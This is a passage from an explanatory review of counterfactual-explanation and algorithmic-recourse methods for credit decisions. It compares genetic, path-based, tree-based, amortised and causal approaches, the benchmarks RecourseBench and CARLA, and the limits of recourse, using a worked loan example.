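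Suppose one candidate for our applicant has an income of 41 thousand and 9 years of employment, and another has 70 thousand and 5 years. Both get the loan, but they are 3.1 and 4.0 away from her. Swapping their years of employment creates two new candidates, one of which has 41 thousand and 5 years. It scores 0.05, just enough for approval, and is only 1.1 away.

The number of queries is roughly the population size times the number of generations. Sharma and colleagues use 500 candidates and 300 generations for diabetes data, which takes about 150,000 queries per explanation. For census data, they use 1,000 candidates and 500 generations, which takes about 500,000. For images of handwritten digits, each explanation takes 30 million queries.

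CERTIFAI discards candidates that miss the target, so every result it returns is valid. DiCE's genetic search instead adds a penalty for distance to a penalty for missing the target, so a close candidate that misses can rank above a more distant one that reaches it. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) found that between 34% and 91% of the DiCE search's results were valid, depending on the data set.

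CERTIFAI's fitness score is 1 divided by the distance, so plausibility depends on the limits the user sets. With no limits, one of its counterfactuals lowered a person's body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, a change Sharma and colleagues themselves call infeasible. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) also criticises the score for leaving out sparsity. Other genetic methods address these gaps. According to *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023), GeCo lets users write feasibility and plausibility rules, while MOC optimises several properties at once.

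### Past applicants as counterfactuals

A lender can avoid implausible combinations of features by searching only among real people. The simplest version returns the nearest training sample that the model approves. It requires one model query per stored case, and the lender can reuse the results for every later applicant. It finds a valid answer whenever at least one approved case respects the restrictions. In tests by Samoilescu and colleagues, such a case existed for every person on four data sets and for 91% of people on census data, where sex, race and marital status had to stay fixed.

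The drawback of using a real person from the training data as the counterfactual is that the nearest approved person may be much farther from the applicant than the nearest approved point. Karimi and colleagues summed the changes each counterfactual required and found that, on the census data, MACE's counterfactuals were 80% to 93% closer than the nearest training sample. On bail data they were only 3% to 8% closer. The bail data have just five features, most with few possible values, so the training cases probably cover most of the combinations.

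Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, raise another objection. Even if the suggested case is real, there may be no realistic way to get there. Their example is a low-skilled mortgage applicant told to double their salary, which would be hard without gaining skills first. FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) therefore looks for a path through other cases:

1. It links every pair of cases that are within a maximum distance of each other. Users can remove links that represent impossible steps, such as getting younger.
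2. It gives each link the weight −log(density) × length, where the density is measured at the link's midpoint. A link through a sparse region therefore counts as longer.
3. It marks as targets the cases that the model approves with enough confidence and that have enough other cases around them.
4. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to find the target with the lowest total weight from the applicant.

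Here are five invented past applicants, scored by the loan model. The last column gives the straight-line distance from our applicant, who has 40 thousand and 3 years.

| Past applicant | Income (thousands) | Years | Score | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 3 | −0.60 | refuse | 0.40 |
| B | 47 | 4 | −0.05 | refuse | 0.86 |
| C | 53 | 5 | 0.65 | approve | 1.64 |
| D | 56 | 6 | 1.20 | approve | 2.19 |
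| E | 36 | 6 | 0.20 | approve | 1.55 |

The nearest approved case is E. A lender that returned it unedited would tell our applicant to stay 3 more years and earn 4 thousand less.

For FACE, we estimate the density at a point as the share of these six people (the five and our applicant) within a distance of 0.8, a crude version of the smooth estimate that Poyiadzi and colleagues use. With a maximum link length of 1, our applicant is linked to A and B, A to B, B to C, and C to D. E has no links, so FACE can't reach it. Three of the six people are within 0.8 of the midpoint between our applicant and B, so that link's weight is −log(0.5) × 0.86 = 0.6. Only two are that close to the midpoint between B and C, so that link's weight is −log(0.33) × 0.78 = 0.9. The path through B to C has a total weight of 1.5. The detour through A is slightly longer, and going on to D adds 0.6, so FACE returns C,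 by way of B.

Raising the maximum link length to 1.6 doesn't help E much. Our applicant gets a direct link to E, but it has a weight of 1.7 because few people are near the link's midpoint. A also gets a link to C, and the path through A to C weighs only 1.2. The confidence requirement affects the advice more. C has f = 0.66, so a lender that required 0.7 would send her on to D.

Reaching C's position takes 13 thousand more income and 2 more years. The summed change is 2.3, more than twice that of the 2 years alone, which would be enough. The lender would accept someone with 40 thousand and 5 years, but FACE rules out this smaller change because nobody in the data has that combination. The path is also weaker evidence than it looks that a person could follow it, because A, B and C are different people and nothing in the data shows that anyone ever moved from one position to the next.

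Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on synthetic two-dimensional data and on images, where it turned a handwritten 0 into an 8 through a series of other zeros. They did not test it on loan applicants. FACE also scales badly. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that a widely used implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases, and therefore runs FACE on only a fraction of the data. For 30,000 customers, the full table of pairs would have 900 million entries. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also looks for a path through likely cases but takes the likelihoods from a Bayesian network, which models how the features depend on one another.

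### Reading the thresholds out of the trees

Anyone who can inspect a tree ensemble can read the thresholds where its decisions change. *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (Tolomei, Haines and colleagues, 2017) uses these thresholds in a method usually called Feature Tweak. For each tree that votes to reject the applicant, the method finds every path that ends in approval and sets the features tested on that path to values just past their thresholds. Because the same change can switch other trees' votes to rejection, it then runs the whole forest on each candidate. It returns the approved candidate closest to the applicant's original features.

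Suppose the lender replaces its formula with three trees and approves a loan if at least two of them vote for it:

- Tree 1 votes yes if employment exceeds 4 years.
- Tree 2 votes yes if income exceeds 50 thousand.
- Tree 3 votes yes if income exceeds 45 thousand and employment exceeds 3.5 years.

Our applicant gets no votes. Feature Tweak produces three candidates: employment of just over 4 years, an income of just over 50 thousand, and an income of just over 45 thousand with just over 3.5 years of employment. Each changes the vote of only the tree it came from, so the method finds no counterfactual. Yet an income of just over 45 thousand with just over 4 years of employment would change the votes of trees 1 and 3.

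A larger margin past each threshold can hide this weakness. With a margin of half a spread, the candidate from tree 3 has 50 thousand and 4.5 years, which also satisfies tree 1. The lender approves, but she has to change more than necessary. Tolomei and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used the method with a forest of 1,000 trees to improve low-quality online adverts. With a margin of 0.01 standard deviations, the method found changes for 58.5% of the adverts. This rose to 77.4% with a margin of 0.5, then fell to 63.2% with a margin of 1, probably because big steps crossed thresholds in other trees.

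Feature Tweak also treats every feature as a continuous number. In Karimi and colleagues' tests on loan and bail data, the original version never returned a counterfactual with permissible values for every feature. It remains in use because it is fast. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) uses it for that reason and because it accepts extra constraints.

Exact solvers avoid the failure in the example by considering all the trees together. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) formulates the search as an integer program and finds optimal counterfactuals within seconds, even for large ensembles. The method can restrict the search to plausible cases by adding an isolation forest, a set of random trees that detects outliers.

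*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem further. Incomes between the same neighbouring thresholds have the same effect on a forest's prediction, so the solver only has to choose an interval for each feature. The three trees above divide income into three intervals and employment into three more, making nine boxes. Among the boxes with two votes, the lowest cost is about 1.0, for an income just over 45 thousand and just over 4 years of employment. In real forests, each feature multiplies the number of boxes, so the paper uses constraint programming, which rules out inconsistent choices during the search.

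Their approach performed best overall across ten data sets, though not in every case. Satisfiability-based solvers did particularly well on forests in which each tree casts one vote, and integer programming was competitive when a lender could set up the program once and reuse it for many applicants. Khouna and colleagues also cite tests in which faster, inexact methods gave advice more than ten times as demanding as the optimum. A lender that can inspect its own forest now has little reason to accept such advice.

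### Training a generator once

All the searches so far start again for each applicant, though they can reuse some preparation. Amortised methods do most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network that turns any refused case into a counterfactual. CFRL, a method by Samoilescu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and needs only the classifier's predictions.

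CFRL first trains an autoencoder. A second network, the actor, receives the compressed case, the current and desired decisions, and any restrictions, and proposes a new compressed case. The decoder turns this into ordinary features, and CFRL resets any that break the restrictions. The reward is 1 if the classifier gives the desired decision and 0 otherwise. This reward has no gradient to follow, so a third network, the critic, is trained to predict it. The critic has a gradient even when the classifier does not, and the actor learns by following it. Other penalties keep the changes small and the results realistic.

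Samoilescu and colleagues train CFRL's actor for 100,000 steps with 128 cases each, which takes about 12.8 million queries to check its proposals. CERTIFAI uses about 500,000 queries per person on the same census data, so CFRL uses fewer queries in total when at least 26 people need counterfactuals. After training, each counterfactual takes a single pass through the networks, and the program can produce thousands in a few seconds.

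Between 87% and 99% of the generator's counterfactuals were valid, depending on the data set, so a lender should run each one through the classifier before sending it. If a counterfactual fails this check, the lender needs another method to find out whether the applicant has any recourse. The lender would also have to retrain the generator whenever it replaced the classifier.

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, describe similar trade-offs across a larger collection of 27 methods. For the methods in this section, they look like this:

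| Method | Access needed | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programs, constraint programming and MACE | The model's internals | Lowest cost within the stated limits and precision, or proof that no recourse exists | Takes too long on large models |
| Growing Spheres | Decisions only | Valid, but not the closest | Changes many features, uses many queries |
| CERTIFAI | Decisions only | Valid, but not the closest | Implausible values if the user sets no limits |
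| Nearest training sample | Decisions and past cases | Valid and a real case | Asks for more change than necessary |
| FACE | Scores and past cases | Valid, real and linked to the applicant through similar cases | Finds no path where data are sparse |
| Feature Tweak | The trees | Valid if it finds anything | Misses changes that need several trees at once |
| CFRL | Decisions, and past cases for training | None | Some answers don't flip the decision |

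## Which toolboxes exist, and how do their methods compare in tests?

A lender that wants to offer counterfactuals seldom has to program the search itself, because several libraries already implement the methods above. Some of these libraries are tools that developers use to explain their own models, and others are benchmarks that researchers use to run many methods on the same data.

### Tools for explaining one's own model

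The DiCE package explains models built with scikit-learn, TensorFlow or PyTorch. The latest release listed in piwheels' *dice-ml* is version 0.12, which came out in July 2025, almost two years after the previous one. Microsoft Research's project page, *DiCE* (2019), now has a note that the research project has concluded. The package remains usable, but lenders cannot count on new features.

Alibi, from Seldon, is a general explanation toolkit. Its counterfactual methods include a basic search, prototype guidance and CFRL, according to Alibi's *Getting Started*. It used to be open source, but Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of alibi* records a switch from the Apache licence to the more restrictive Business Source License. According to Seldon's *MLOps shouldn't stop at deployment*, academic and test use is free, but production use requires a licence. A lender would therefore need one to explain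 real refusals with Alibi.

*CEML* (Artelt, 2019) has the simplest interface of the three. Version 0.7 requires Python 3.8, which lost official support in October 2024, so the library suits experiments better than new products.

### What one call asks of the user

A call to CEML takes a trained model, the applicant's features, the desired class and, optionally, a list of the features that may change. Artelt's example sets this list to "None", which allows every feature to change. The call includes no training data, so the library cannot divide each change by the feature's typical spread. With a plain p-norm, the common default, the advice therefore depends on each feature's units unless the lender rescales the features first.

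DiCE also requires training data, or at least a description of the features, and the number of counterfactuals wanted. Users can choose to fix certain features or limit their ranges. In an example without these restrictions from InterpretML's guide, DiCE suggests that a married 29-year-old woman with a blue-collar job at a private company would be predicted to have a high income if she had a government job and were single. Two of ten counterfactuals for the same woman change her gender. When the guide restricts the search to education and occupation, DiCE suggests a master's degree and a job in sales.

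A permitted range, however, limits only the values that the search introduces. In the guide's example, education is restricted to a doctorate or professional school, but DiCE returns two counterfactuals that leave the woman's high-school education unchanged. A range also can't specify that age can only increase. According to the guide, a future release will support such constraints, but that seems less likely now that the research project has ended.

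CounterfactualExplanations.jl, a package for the programming language Julia, lets users restrict the direction in which each feature can change. According to Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, a feature can be set to move both ways (the default), only up, only down, or not at all. These options don't yet work for searches in a compressed (latent) space. The package includes ten methods and lets users combine parts of them, such as DiCE's diversity term with REVISE's latent search.

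Even a sensible constraint may not produce useful advice. In one example, Altmeyer generates counterfactuals for ten would-be borrowers and specifies only that age must not fall. Most of the borrowers would need a higher income and a higher age. This satisfies the constraint, but borrowers can only wait to get older.

### Benchmarks before 2026

In 2020, Karimi and colleagues noted that recourse research had many separate implementations but no benchmark for comparing them. They proposed an online challenge with a fixed classifier, test set and cost function.

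*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods on three data sets, using a logistic regression and a small neural network. No method won on every measure. DiCE and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues changed the fewest features, while Growing Spheres was fastest, at about a hundredth of a second per case.

The CARLA benchmark also measured how often each method changed features that should have stayed fixed, which were age, sex and race in the census data. With the neural network, DiCE changed an average of 0.17 of these features per counterfactual, compared with 1.33 for REVISE and about 1.4 for FACE. Methods that aim for realistic cases, such as REVISE and FACE, can therefore give advice that nobody could follow, at least in these implementations.

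CARLA is now dated. CHARM Lab, a research group at the University of Waterloo, later built a benchmark on it that still required Python 3.7, and the lab listed moving to a newer version among its unfinished tasks. Other groups built new toolboxes. *ReLax* (Guo, Xiong and Yadav, 2023) uses JAX, a framework for computation on graphics processors, which makes it fast but hard to combine with methods written for other frameworks. *RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) collects methods for finding robust counterfactuals, which should stay valid under small changes, for example to the model.

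*CEL* (July 2026) presents a library that covers 14 methods and 18 data sets, and describes earlier libraries as often outdated. It reports seven distance measures, reflecting how little agreement there is on the right one.

### How RecourseBench works

RecourseBench, released in June 2026, has the largest collection of methods, with 27. Ahmed and colleagues tested them on four data sets:

- Adult: census records, with high income as the desired prediction.
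- COMPAS: records of criminal defendants, with no reoffending as the desired prediction.
- Credit: borrowers, with no default as the desired prediction.
- Boston Housing: house prices, converted into two classes.

They trained four types of model on each: a linear model, a neural network with two hidden layers, a random forest of 100 trees, and a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of several networks. Not every method works with every model, which leaves roughly 200 combinations. For each combination, they drew up to 50 test cases with an unfavourable prediction.

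The tests measure five things for each combination: validity, sparsity, straight-line distance from the original case, plausibility (the distance to the five nearest training cases), and total running time. Most methods ran with the settings their inventors recommend, so better tuning might change the rankings.

### What happens when the model gets more complex

The table gives results for six methods on COMPAS. Running times cover all the cases together, on a laptop.

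| Method | Validity, linear model | Validity, neural network | Seconds, linear model | Seconds, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's algorithm | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 40 |
| DiCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 265 | 255 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| FACE | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| CFVAE | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LARR | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

CFVAE trains an autoencoder to produce counterfactuals directly. LARR fits a linear approximation to the model around each case and uses it to search for counterfactuals. A poor approximation probably explains why LARR failed on the neural network, although it reached a validity of 0.78 on the Credit network and 1.00 on the Boston Housing network. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that researchers should not validate a method on simple models alone.

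DiCE kept its perfect validity but took over 250 seconds, or about 5 seconds per person. That is fast enough for letters sent by post but slow for a website. According to the paper's text, Wachter's algorithm runs in under a second. This is true for the linear model, but the same 50 cases took 40 seconds on the neural network. The times also favour methods that do most of their work in advance. CFRL took half a second on COMPAS, which can hardly include training its generator.

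Feature Tweak was by far the slowest method, despite its reputation for speed. It found a valid counterfactual for every case, but needed more than 11 hours for the Credit data. The forests in this test had no depth limit, and deep trees contain many paths to approval for the method to check.

### What the counterfactuals look like on credit data

The methods are designed for different goals, so their results on the Credit data differ. These figures are for the neural network, which takes 20 input columns.

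| Method | Validity | Columns changed | Distance from the applicant | Distance from real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's algorithm | 0.70 | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| REVISE | 0.58 | 9.0 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| CoGS | 0.98 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| FACE | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| DiCE | 1.00 | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| CFRL | 0.96 | 9.3 | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| ROAR | 1.00 | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.23 |
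| CFVAE | 1.00 | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| C-CHVAE | 1.00 | 11.9 | 2.11 | 0.90 |

CoGS, a genetic search, usually changes a single column and almost always succeeds, which makes it attractive for lending. CFVAE's counterfactuals are the closest to real cases, but they are almost five times as far from the applicant as those from CoGS. C-CHVAE is also designed to produce realistic counterfactuals, but in these tests they are far from real cases.

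Wachter's algorithm seems to give the easiest advice partly because the distance averages leave out the cases in which a method failed. The published figures show this omission. On the COMPAS network, CFVAE had a validity of 0.38, or 19 out of 50, and its average of 3.474 changed features is 66 divided by 19. The distance of 0.17 for Wachter's algorithm therefore describes only the 70% of applicants for whom it worked, probably those who were already closest to approval, while CoGS's average covers nearly everyone.

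ROAR, which looks for counterfactuals that survive retraining, changes all 20 columns. These include sex and age group, which Ahmed and colleagues say must stay fixed in this data set. On COMPAS, ROAR changes all seven columns, including the fixed features age group, race and sex. Unlike CARLA's tables, RecourseBench's main tables don't count such violations. Breaking the restrictions can even raise a method's validity score, because a method that respects them must sometimes report that it found nothing.

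Ahmed and colleagues also tested validity under a changed model and, separately, methods that return several counterfactuals. In the second test, they asked for up to five counterfactuals per applicant on German credit data. With the neural network, all of DiCE's suggestions were valid. They were also more varied, about four times as far apart as those of Diverse Dist., a method that selects from existing cases. But they were almost five times as far from the applicant, which makes them harder to act on, and DiCE took 438 seconds, compared with 1.2 for Diverse Dist.

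### Do the implementations match the original papers?

A benchmark can mislead if its version of a method differs from the original. Ahmed and colleagues therefore sorted the 27 methods by what their inventors had made available. They could use both the original code and data for 18 methods, only the data for two, and neither for seven, including Wachter's algorithm, REVISE, FACE and Feature Tweak.

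They then listed each paper's main claims, set aside mathematical proofs, and reran experiments where they could. A number counted as reproduced if it fell within 15% of the published one. They also calculated a coefficient of variation,

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / |m|,

where n is the number of results compared, m their mean and s their standard deviation. For example, APAS, another method for robust counterfactuals, had a published sparsity score of 0.093 on credit data, and the rerun gave 0.068. The mean is 0.0805 and the standard deviation 0.0177, so CV* is 1.125 × 0.0177 / 0.0805 = 0.247. Identical results would give zero.

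Such comparisons were possible for 15 methods. Added together, 517 of 725 numbers passed, or 71%, but the methods varied widely:

| Method | Numbers within 15% of the original |
|---|---|
| CFVAE | 32 of 32 |
| APAS | 57 of 58 |
| ROAR | 36 of 72 |
| Diverse Dist. | 57 of 132 |
| CFRL | 3 of 7 |
| Growing Spheres | 1 of 4 |

For the other 12 methods, the logs contain no systematic comparison with published results. These methods include Wachter's algorithm, DiCE, REVISE, FACE and C-CHVAE, which are among the best known. Ahmed and colleagues ran smaller checks on them, such as whether Wachter's algorithm crosses the decision threshold in a simple example. Passing such a check makes a major programming error less likely, but it is only weak evidence that the method performs as well as its inventors reported.

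A faithful implementation also doesn't guarantee good results on new data. CFVAE matched its published results on census data, usually to within 1%, but had a validity of only 0.38 on the COMPAS network.

### How far to trust the rankings

With 50 cases, small differences between methods could be due to chance. A validity of 0.74, for example, is 37 successes out of 50, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

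Most results also come from a single run. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the COMPAS tests with four random samples and found only minor variation among them, but some of the new averages are far from the main results. On the neural network, CFVAE's validity was 0.77 instead of 0.38, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 between samples. The validity of Wachter's algorithm rose from 0.74 to 0.875, and DiCE's average distance tripled from 0.44 to 1.33. The choice of cases can hardly explain gaps this large, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. LARR failed in all four samples and DiCE always succeeded, so those two results look reliable, unlike CFVAE's low validity in the main results.

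The distances are even harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they are only a proxy for human effort, and that judging whether advice is feasible often requires studies with people. Their scaling also makes the distances depend on extreme values, because it sets the lowest value of each numerical feature to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose the lender's customers earn up to 200 thousand euros and have up to 40 years of employment. For our applicant, 16 thousand more income counts as 0.08 and 2 more years of employment as 0.05. If a single customer who earns a million joins the data, the income change shrinks to 0.016 and becomes the smaller of the two, although it is no easier for her to make.

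Categories distort the distance in the other direction. Each category has its own column, so switching occupations changes two columns by 1 each, which gives a distance of 1.41. By this measure, switching occupations takes more effort than going from the lowest income in the data to the highest.

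## When is a counterfactual advice that a person can act on?

A counterfactual is useful as advice only if the applicant can carry it out and nothing else changes in the meantime that would cause another refusal. Two more years with the same employer is a small change by the distance measures above, but someone on a one-year contract can't make it.

### Listing the permitted changes

Ustun and colleagues deal with the first condition by searching only the action set A(x), the changes open to the applicant. If applicants can freely change every feature that a linear model uses, they all have recourse, as long as the model approves anyone at all. This guarantee can fail if one feature is immutable and the others have upper limits. Suppose our lender also subtracts 2 points from anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan. If our applicant had defaulted, she would be 2.8 points short. Suppose also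 that she could earn at most 20 thousand more and stay at most 4 more years. She would gain at most 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 points, so she would have no recourse. Without the limits, the program could tell her to earn 56 thousand more, which she could not do.

Ustun and colleagues found a case of this in data on 30,000 credit card customers. They trained nine logistic regressions that differed in how strongly training discouraged the use of many features. Test error hardly changed, but the models with the fewest features left some people without recourse. The median person with recourse also had to move at least 39 percentiles on some feature, up from 20. The people without recourse lacked it because of a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted, which a lender could replace with one that records only recent defaults. If our lender counted only defaults from the past three years, 3 more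 years in the job would clear our applicant's penalty and add 1.2 points, which is enough.

The cost of recourse also depends on who is in the training data. In a second experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on everyone and another only on people aged 35 and over. Both models approved the same share of applicants overall, but the median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

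An action set can still permit bad advice if its rules are too loose. In the second experiment, everything except age and number of dependants could change freely. The changes listed for one 28-year-old included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1.

### Applicants with no way to be approved

Rules for single features also miss the links between features. Someone who adds two years of account history also gets two years older, and someone who retires no longer works five days a week. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) includes such links when computing a person's reachable set, which is every combination of features the person could reach. The method then runs the model on each combination. If the model rejects all of them, the person has no recourse. The method needs only black-box access to the model, and a lender can reuse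 the sets for every model it considers. But because the method lists every combination, it works only when each feature has a limited number of values.

Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features: whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can only change from no to yes. The most accurate model denies loans to exactly the people for whom both are yes, so 42 people in the example can never get one.

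On three credit data sets, between 0.2% and 31.3% of refused applicants had no recourse, depending on the data and the model. These are minimum figures, because Kothari and colleagues used only rules that hold for everyone, and real applicants face further limits. With a logistic regression on home-equity credit data, 22.2% had no recourse, but only about 1% appeared to have none when the rules covered just whole numbers and one-way changes.

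Software that handles only simple rules therefore gives impossible advice. On the same data and model, Ustun's earlier method did so for 41.1% of refused applicants and DiCE for 34.4%. (Ustun is a co-author of both papers.) DiCE also found nothing for another 21.0% who had recourse. A lender that sees an error message at least knows something is wrong, but it may send an applicant an impossible suggestion in a letter.

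Kothari and colleagues suggest that lenders choose, among equally accurate models, the one that leaves the fewest people without recourse. On the home-equity data, XGBoost, a popular type of tree ensemble, left 22.3% of refused applicants without recourse, compared with 31.3% for a random forest. But *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports the opposite ranking on what appear to be the same data, with 53.1% for XGBoost and 31.3% for a random forest. The type of model is evidently a poor guide, so a lender has to check the particular model it intends to use.

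A lender can sometimes prove, without running the model, that an applicant has recourse. Suppose the applicant's reachable set contains 5% of all the good borrowers in the data. A model that refused everyone in the set would wrongly refuse at least 5% of good borrowers. So any model that wrongly refuses less than 5% of them must approve at least one combination of features that the applicant can reach.

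Checking people one at a time reveals little about future applicants. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead search for whole groups without recourse, each defined by a range for every feature. In the loan example with the default penalty, suppose a group includes everyone who has defaulted, earns at most 40 thousand and has at most 3 years of employment. The best-placed person in this group earns 40 thousand and has 3 years of employment. If everyone can add at most 20 thousand and 4 years, even this person ends up 0.2 points short. Nobody else in the group can do better, so this one calculation shows that the whole group lacks recourse.

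Their program, ReVer, finds the largest such group, though only for linear models. On the home-equity data, an audit of the individual training cases suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the subgroups tested. ReVer confirmed this for only 54.2%.

ReVer also needs no data about people. Lawless and colleagues applied it to Pennsylvania's sentencing risk score, which has a public formula but no public data. An offender with fewer than 5 points counts as low-risk. ReVer found two groups, defined by age and gender alone, whose members cannot score that low even with the most favourable criminal record possible. One group is men aged 21 to 25.

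### Which single feature is worth changing?

Lenders in the United States have to tell refused applicants the principal reasons. Many list the features with the largest SHAP or LIME weights, usually up to four. Cheon and colleagues propose listing features by their responsiveness score, which is the share of permitted changes to one feature that lead to approval:

responsiveness of feature j = (permitted changes to j that lead to approval) / (all permitted changes to j).

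The count includes automatic side effects, such as getting older. Suppose our applicant can add 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 years of employment, or increase their income by 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 thousand. Four of the five employment changes are enough, so employment scores 0.8. Only the two largest income changes are enough, so income scores 0.4. A score of 0 means no change to that feature alone is enough.

The score depends on the list of permitted changes. If income could rise by up to 80 thousand in the same steps, 17 of the 20 changes would work, giving income a score of 0.85, higher than employment's. Most of the added changes are far beyond what she could manage, so the list needs realistic limits.

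With the logistic regression on home-equity data, 41.0% of refused applicants could be approved by changing one feature, 36.8% had to change several at once, and 22.2% had no recourse. A list of features to change one at a time can therefore help at most 41.0% of them. SHAP's lists contained at least one useful feature for 22.7% of refused applicants, just over half of those such a list could help, and LIME's lists did so for 7.3%. Leaving out features that nobody can change raised SHAP's figure to 29.7%.

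A letter that names a useful feature can still mislead if it doesn't say how much to change it. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. An XGBoost model would approve her at 66% or at 50%, but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have to earn at least 581 less to be approved if nothing else changed. A counterfactual explanation at least gives the number. But if it gave the first applicant a target of 66% and she paid off more than she needed to, she could be refused again, so she also needs to know how far the approved range extends.

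### One action can change several features

The methods so far mostly give the applicant a set of feature values to reach. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice should start from the actions people take, because one action can change several features. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each feature from its causes and from a term for everything particular to the individual. They model an action as an intervention that sets one feature to a new value and thereby changes the features that depend on it.

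Suppose each year with an employer raises income by 3 thousand:

income = 3 × years + u.

The effect of staying t more years then takes three steps to compute:

1. Find the applicant's own u. She earns 40 thousand after 3 years, so u = 40 − 9 = 31.
2. Set her years of employment to 3 + t.
3. Recompute her income, which becomes 3 × (3 + t) + 31 = 40 + 3t.

Her score is now −0.8 + 0.55t, so she needs about 1.45 more years instead of 2. The general problem is to

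minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x′) = the desired output,

where A is the set of actions and x′ is the result of taking them, side effects included.

Minimising the cost of the action, instead of the distance between two points, changes the answer. Waiting 1.45 years has a cost of 0.73 in units of spread, but the point she reaches is 1.16 away from where she started because her income has risen too. A search that minimises distance selects the point with 2 more years and unchanged income, which is only 1.00 away, although she would have to turn down pay rises to reach it.

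REVISE's latent search also gave 1.45 years, but it would add years of employment whenever her income rose. A pay rise doesn't lengthen her employment in the causal model, so she would still need 16 thousand more if she changed only her income.

Side effects can also make advice fail. Suppose our applicant follows the advice to earn 16 thousand more by moving to a new employer. Her income rises to 56 thousand, but her years with her current employer drop to zero. Her score falls from −0.8 to −1.2, and the lender refuses her again. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on an ordinary counterfactual is certain to work only if the features the person changes don't influence any others. Otherwise the person would have to keep the other features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible.

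### What if the causal model is wrong?

If our applicant's pay rises by 1 thousand a year instead of 3, her score after 1.45 years is −0.15 and she would still be rejected. She needs to wait about 1.78 years in total.

More data can't always prevent such mistakes. After a training course, for example, people's incomes might be spread evenly between 40 and 60 thousand. Those who would earn least without the course might also earn least with it, or the order might be reversed. A randomised trial would produce the same figures in both cases, because nobody both takes and skips the course. But the person who would earn least without the course would earn 40 thousand after it in the first case and 60 thousand in the second. With 3 years of employment, she would get the loan only in the second case.

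Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, use a pair of models like these to prove that when the changed features affect other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, however much data they have. The researchers therefore propose two ways to find actions that will probably work.

One assumes that each feature is some function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and averages over many functions that fit the data. It accepts an action only if the expected output clears the threshold by a margin:

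average of f(x′) − γ × standard deviation of f(x′) ≥ 0.5,

where a larger γ means more caution. To see the effect, apply the same rule to the loan score, whose threshold is zero. Suppose our applicant's pay is equally likely to rise by 1, 3 or 5 thousand a year. With γ = 0, the advice is still 1.45 years. With γ = 1 it is 1.71 years, which fails if her pay rises by only 1 thousand a year. With γ = 2 it is 2.07 years, slightly more than the 2 years that would be enough even if her pay never rose. In this example, the benefit of the causal model disappears once the lender wants to be reasonably sure.

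The other approach assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, though she may differ from that average. Both approaches still require someone to state which features influence which. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, both gave more reliable advice than methods that relied on a single estimated model.

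In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) try to relieve experts of some of this work. They train a generator with two kinds of constraint, penalising counterfactuals that violate either. Experts write the hard constraints, for example that age can't fall, or that anyone who gains a qualification must also get older. A causal discovery algorithm infers the soft constraints by testing which features remain related after accounting for the others.

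FCx does not guarantee feasible counterfactuals, although Markou and colleagues say it does. In their tests on four data sets, between 75% and 95% of its counterfactuals satisfied the hard constraints. On the Adult census data, the version trained only on the rule that age cannot decrease gave a quarter of people a counterfactual in which they were younger. It still did better than the competing methods on those data, the best of which satisfied the rule 65% of the time. FCx enforces its constraints with a penalty, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. A lender could prevent violations of the age rule by resetting age afterwards, as CFRL does with restricted features, and then checking that the decision still changes.

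The soft constraints depend on whether two features vary together, which is the same in both directions, so they can't represent a one-way effect. For example, staying in a job raises pay, but a pay rise doesn't add years of employment.

### Is recourse the right thing to offer?

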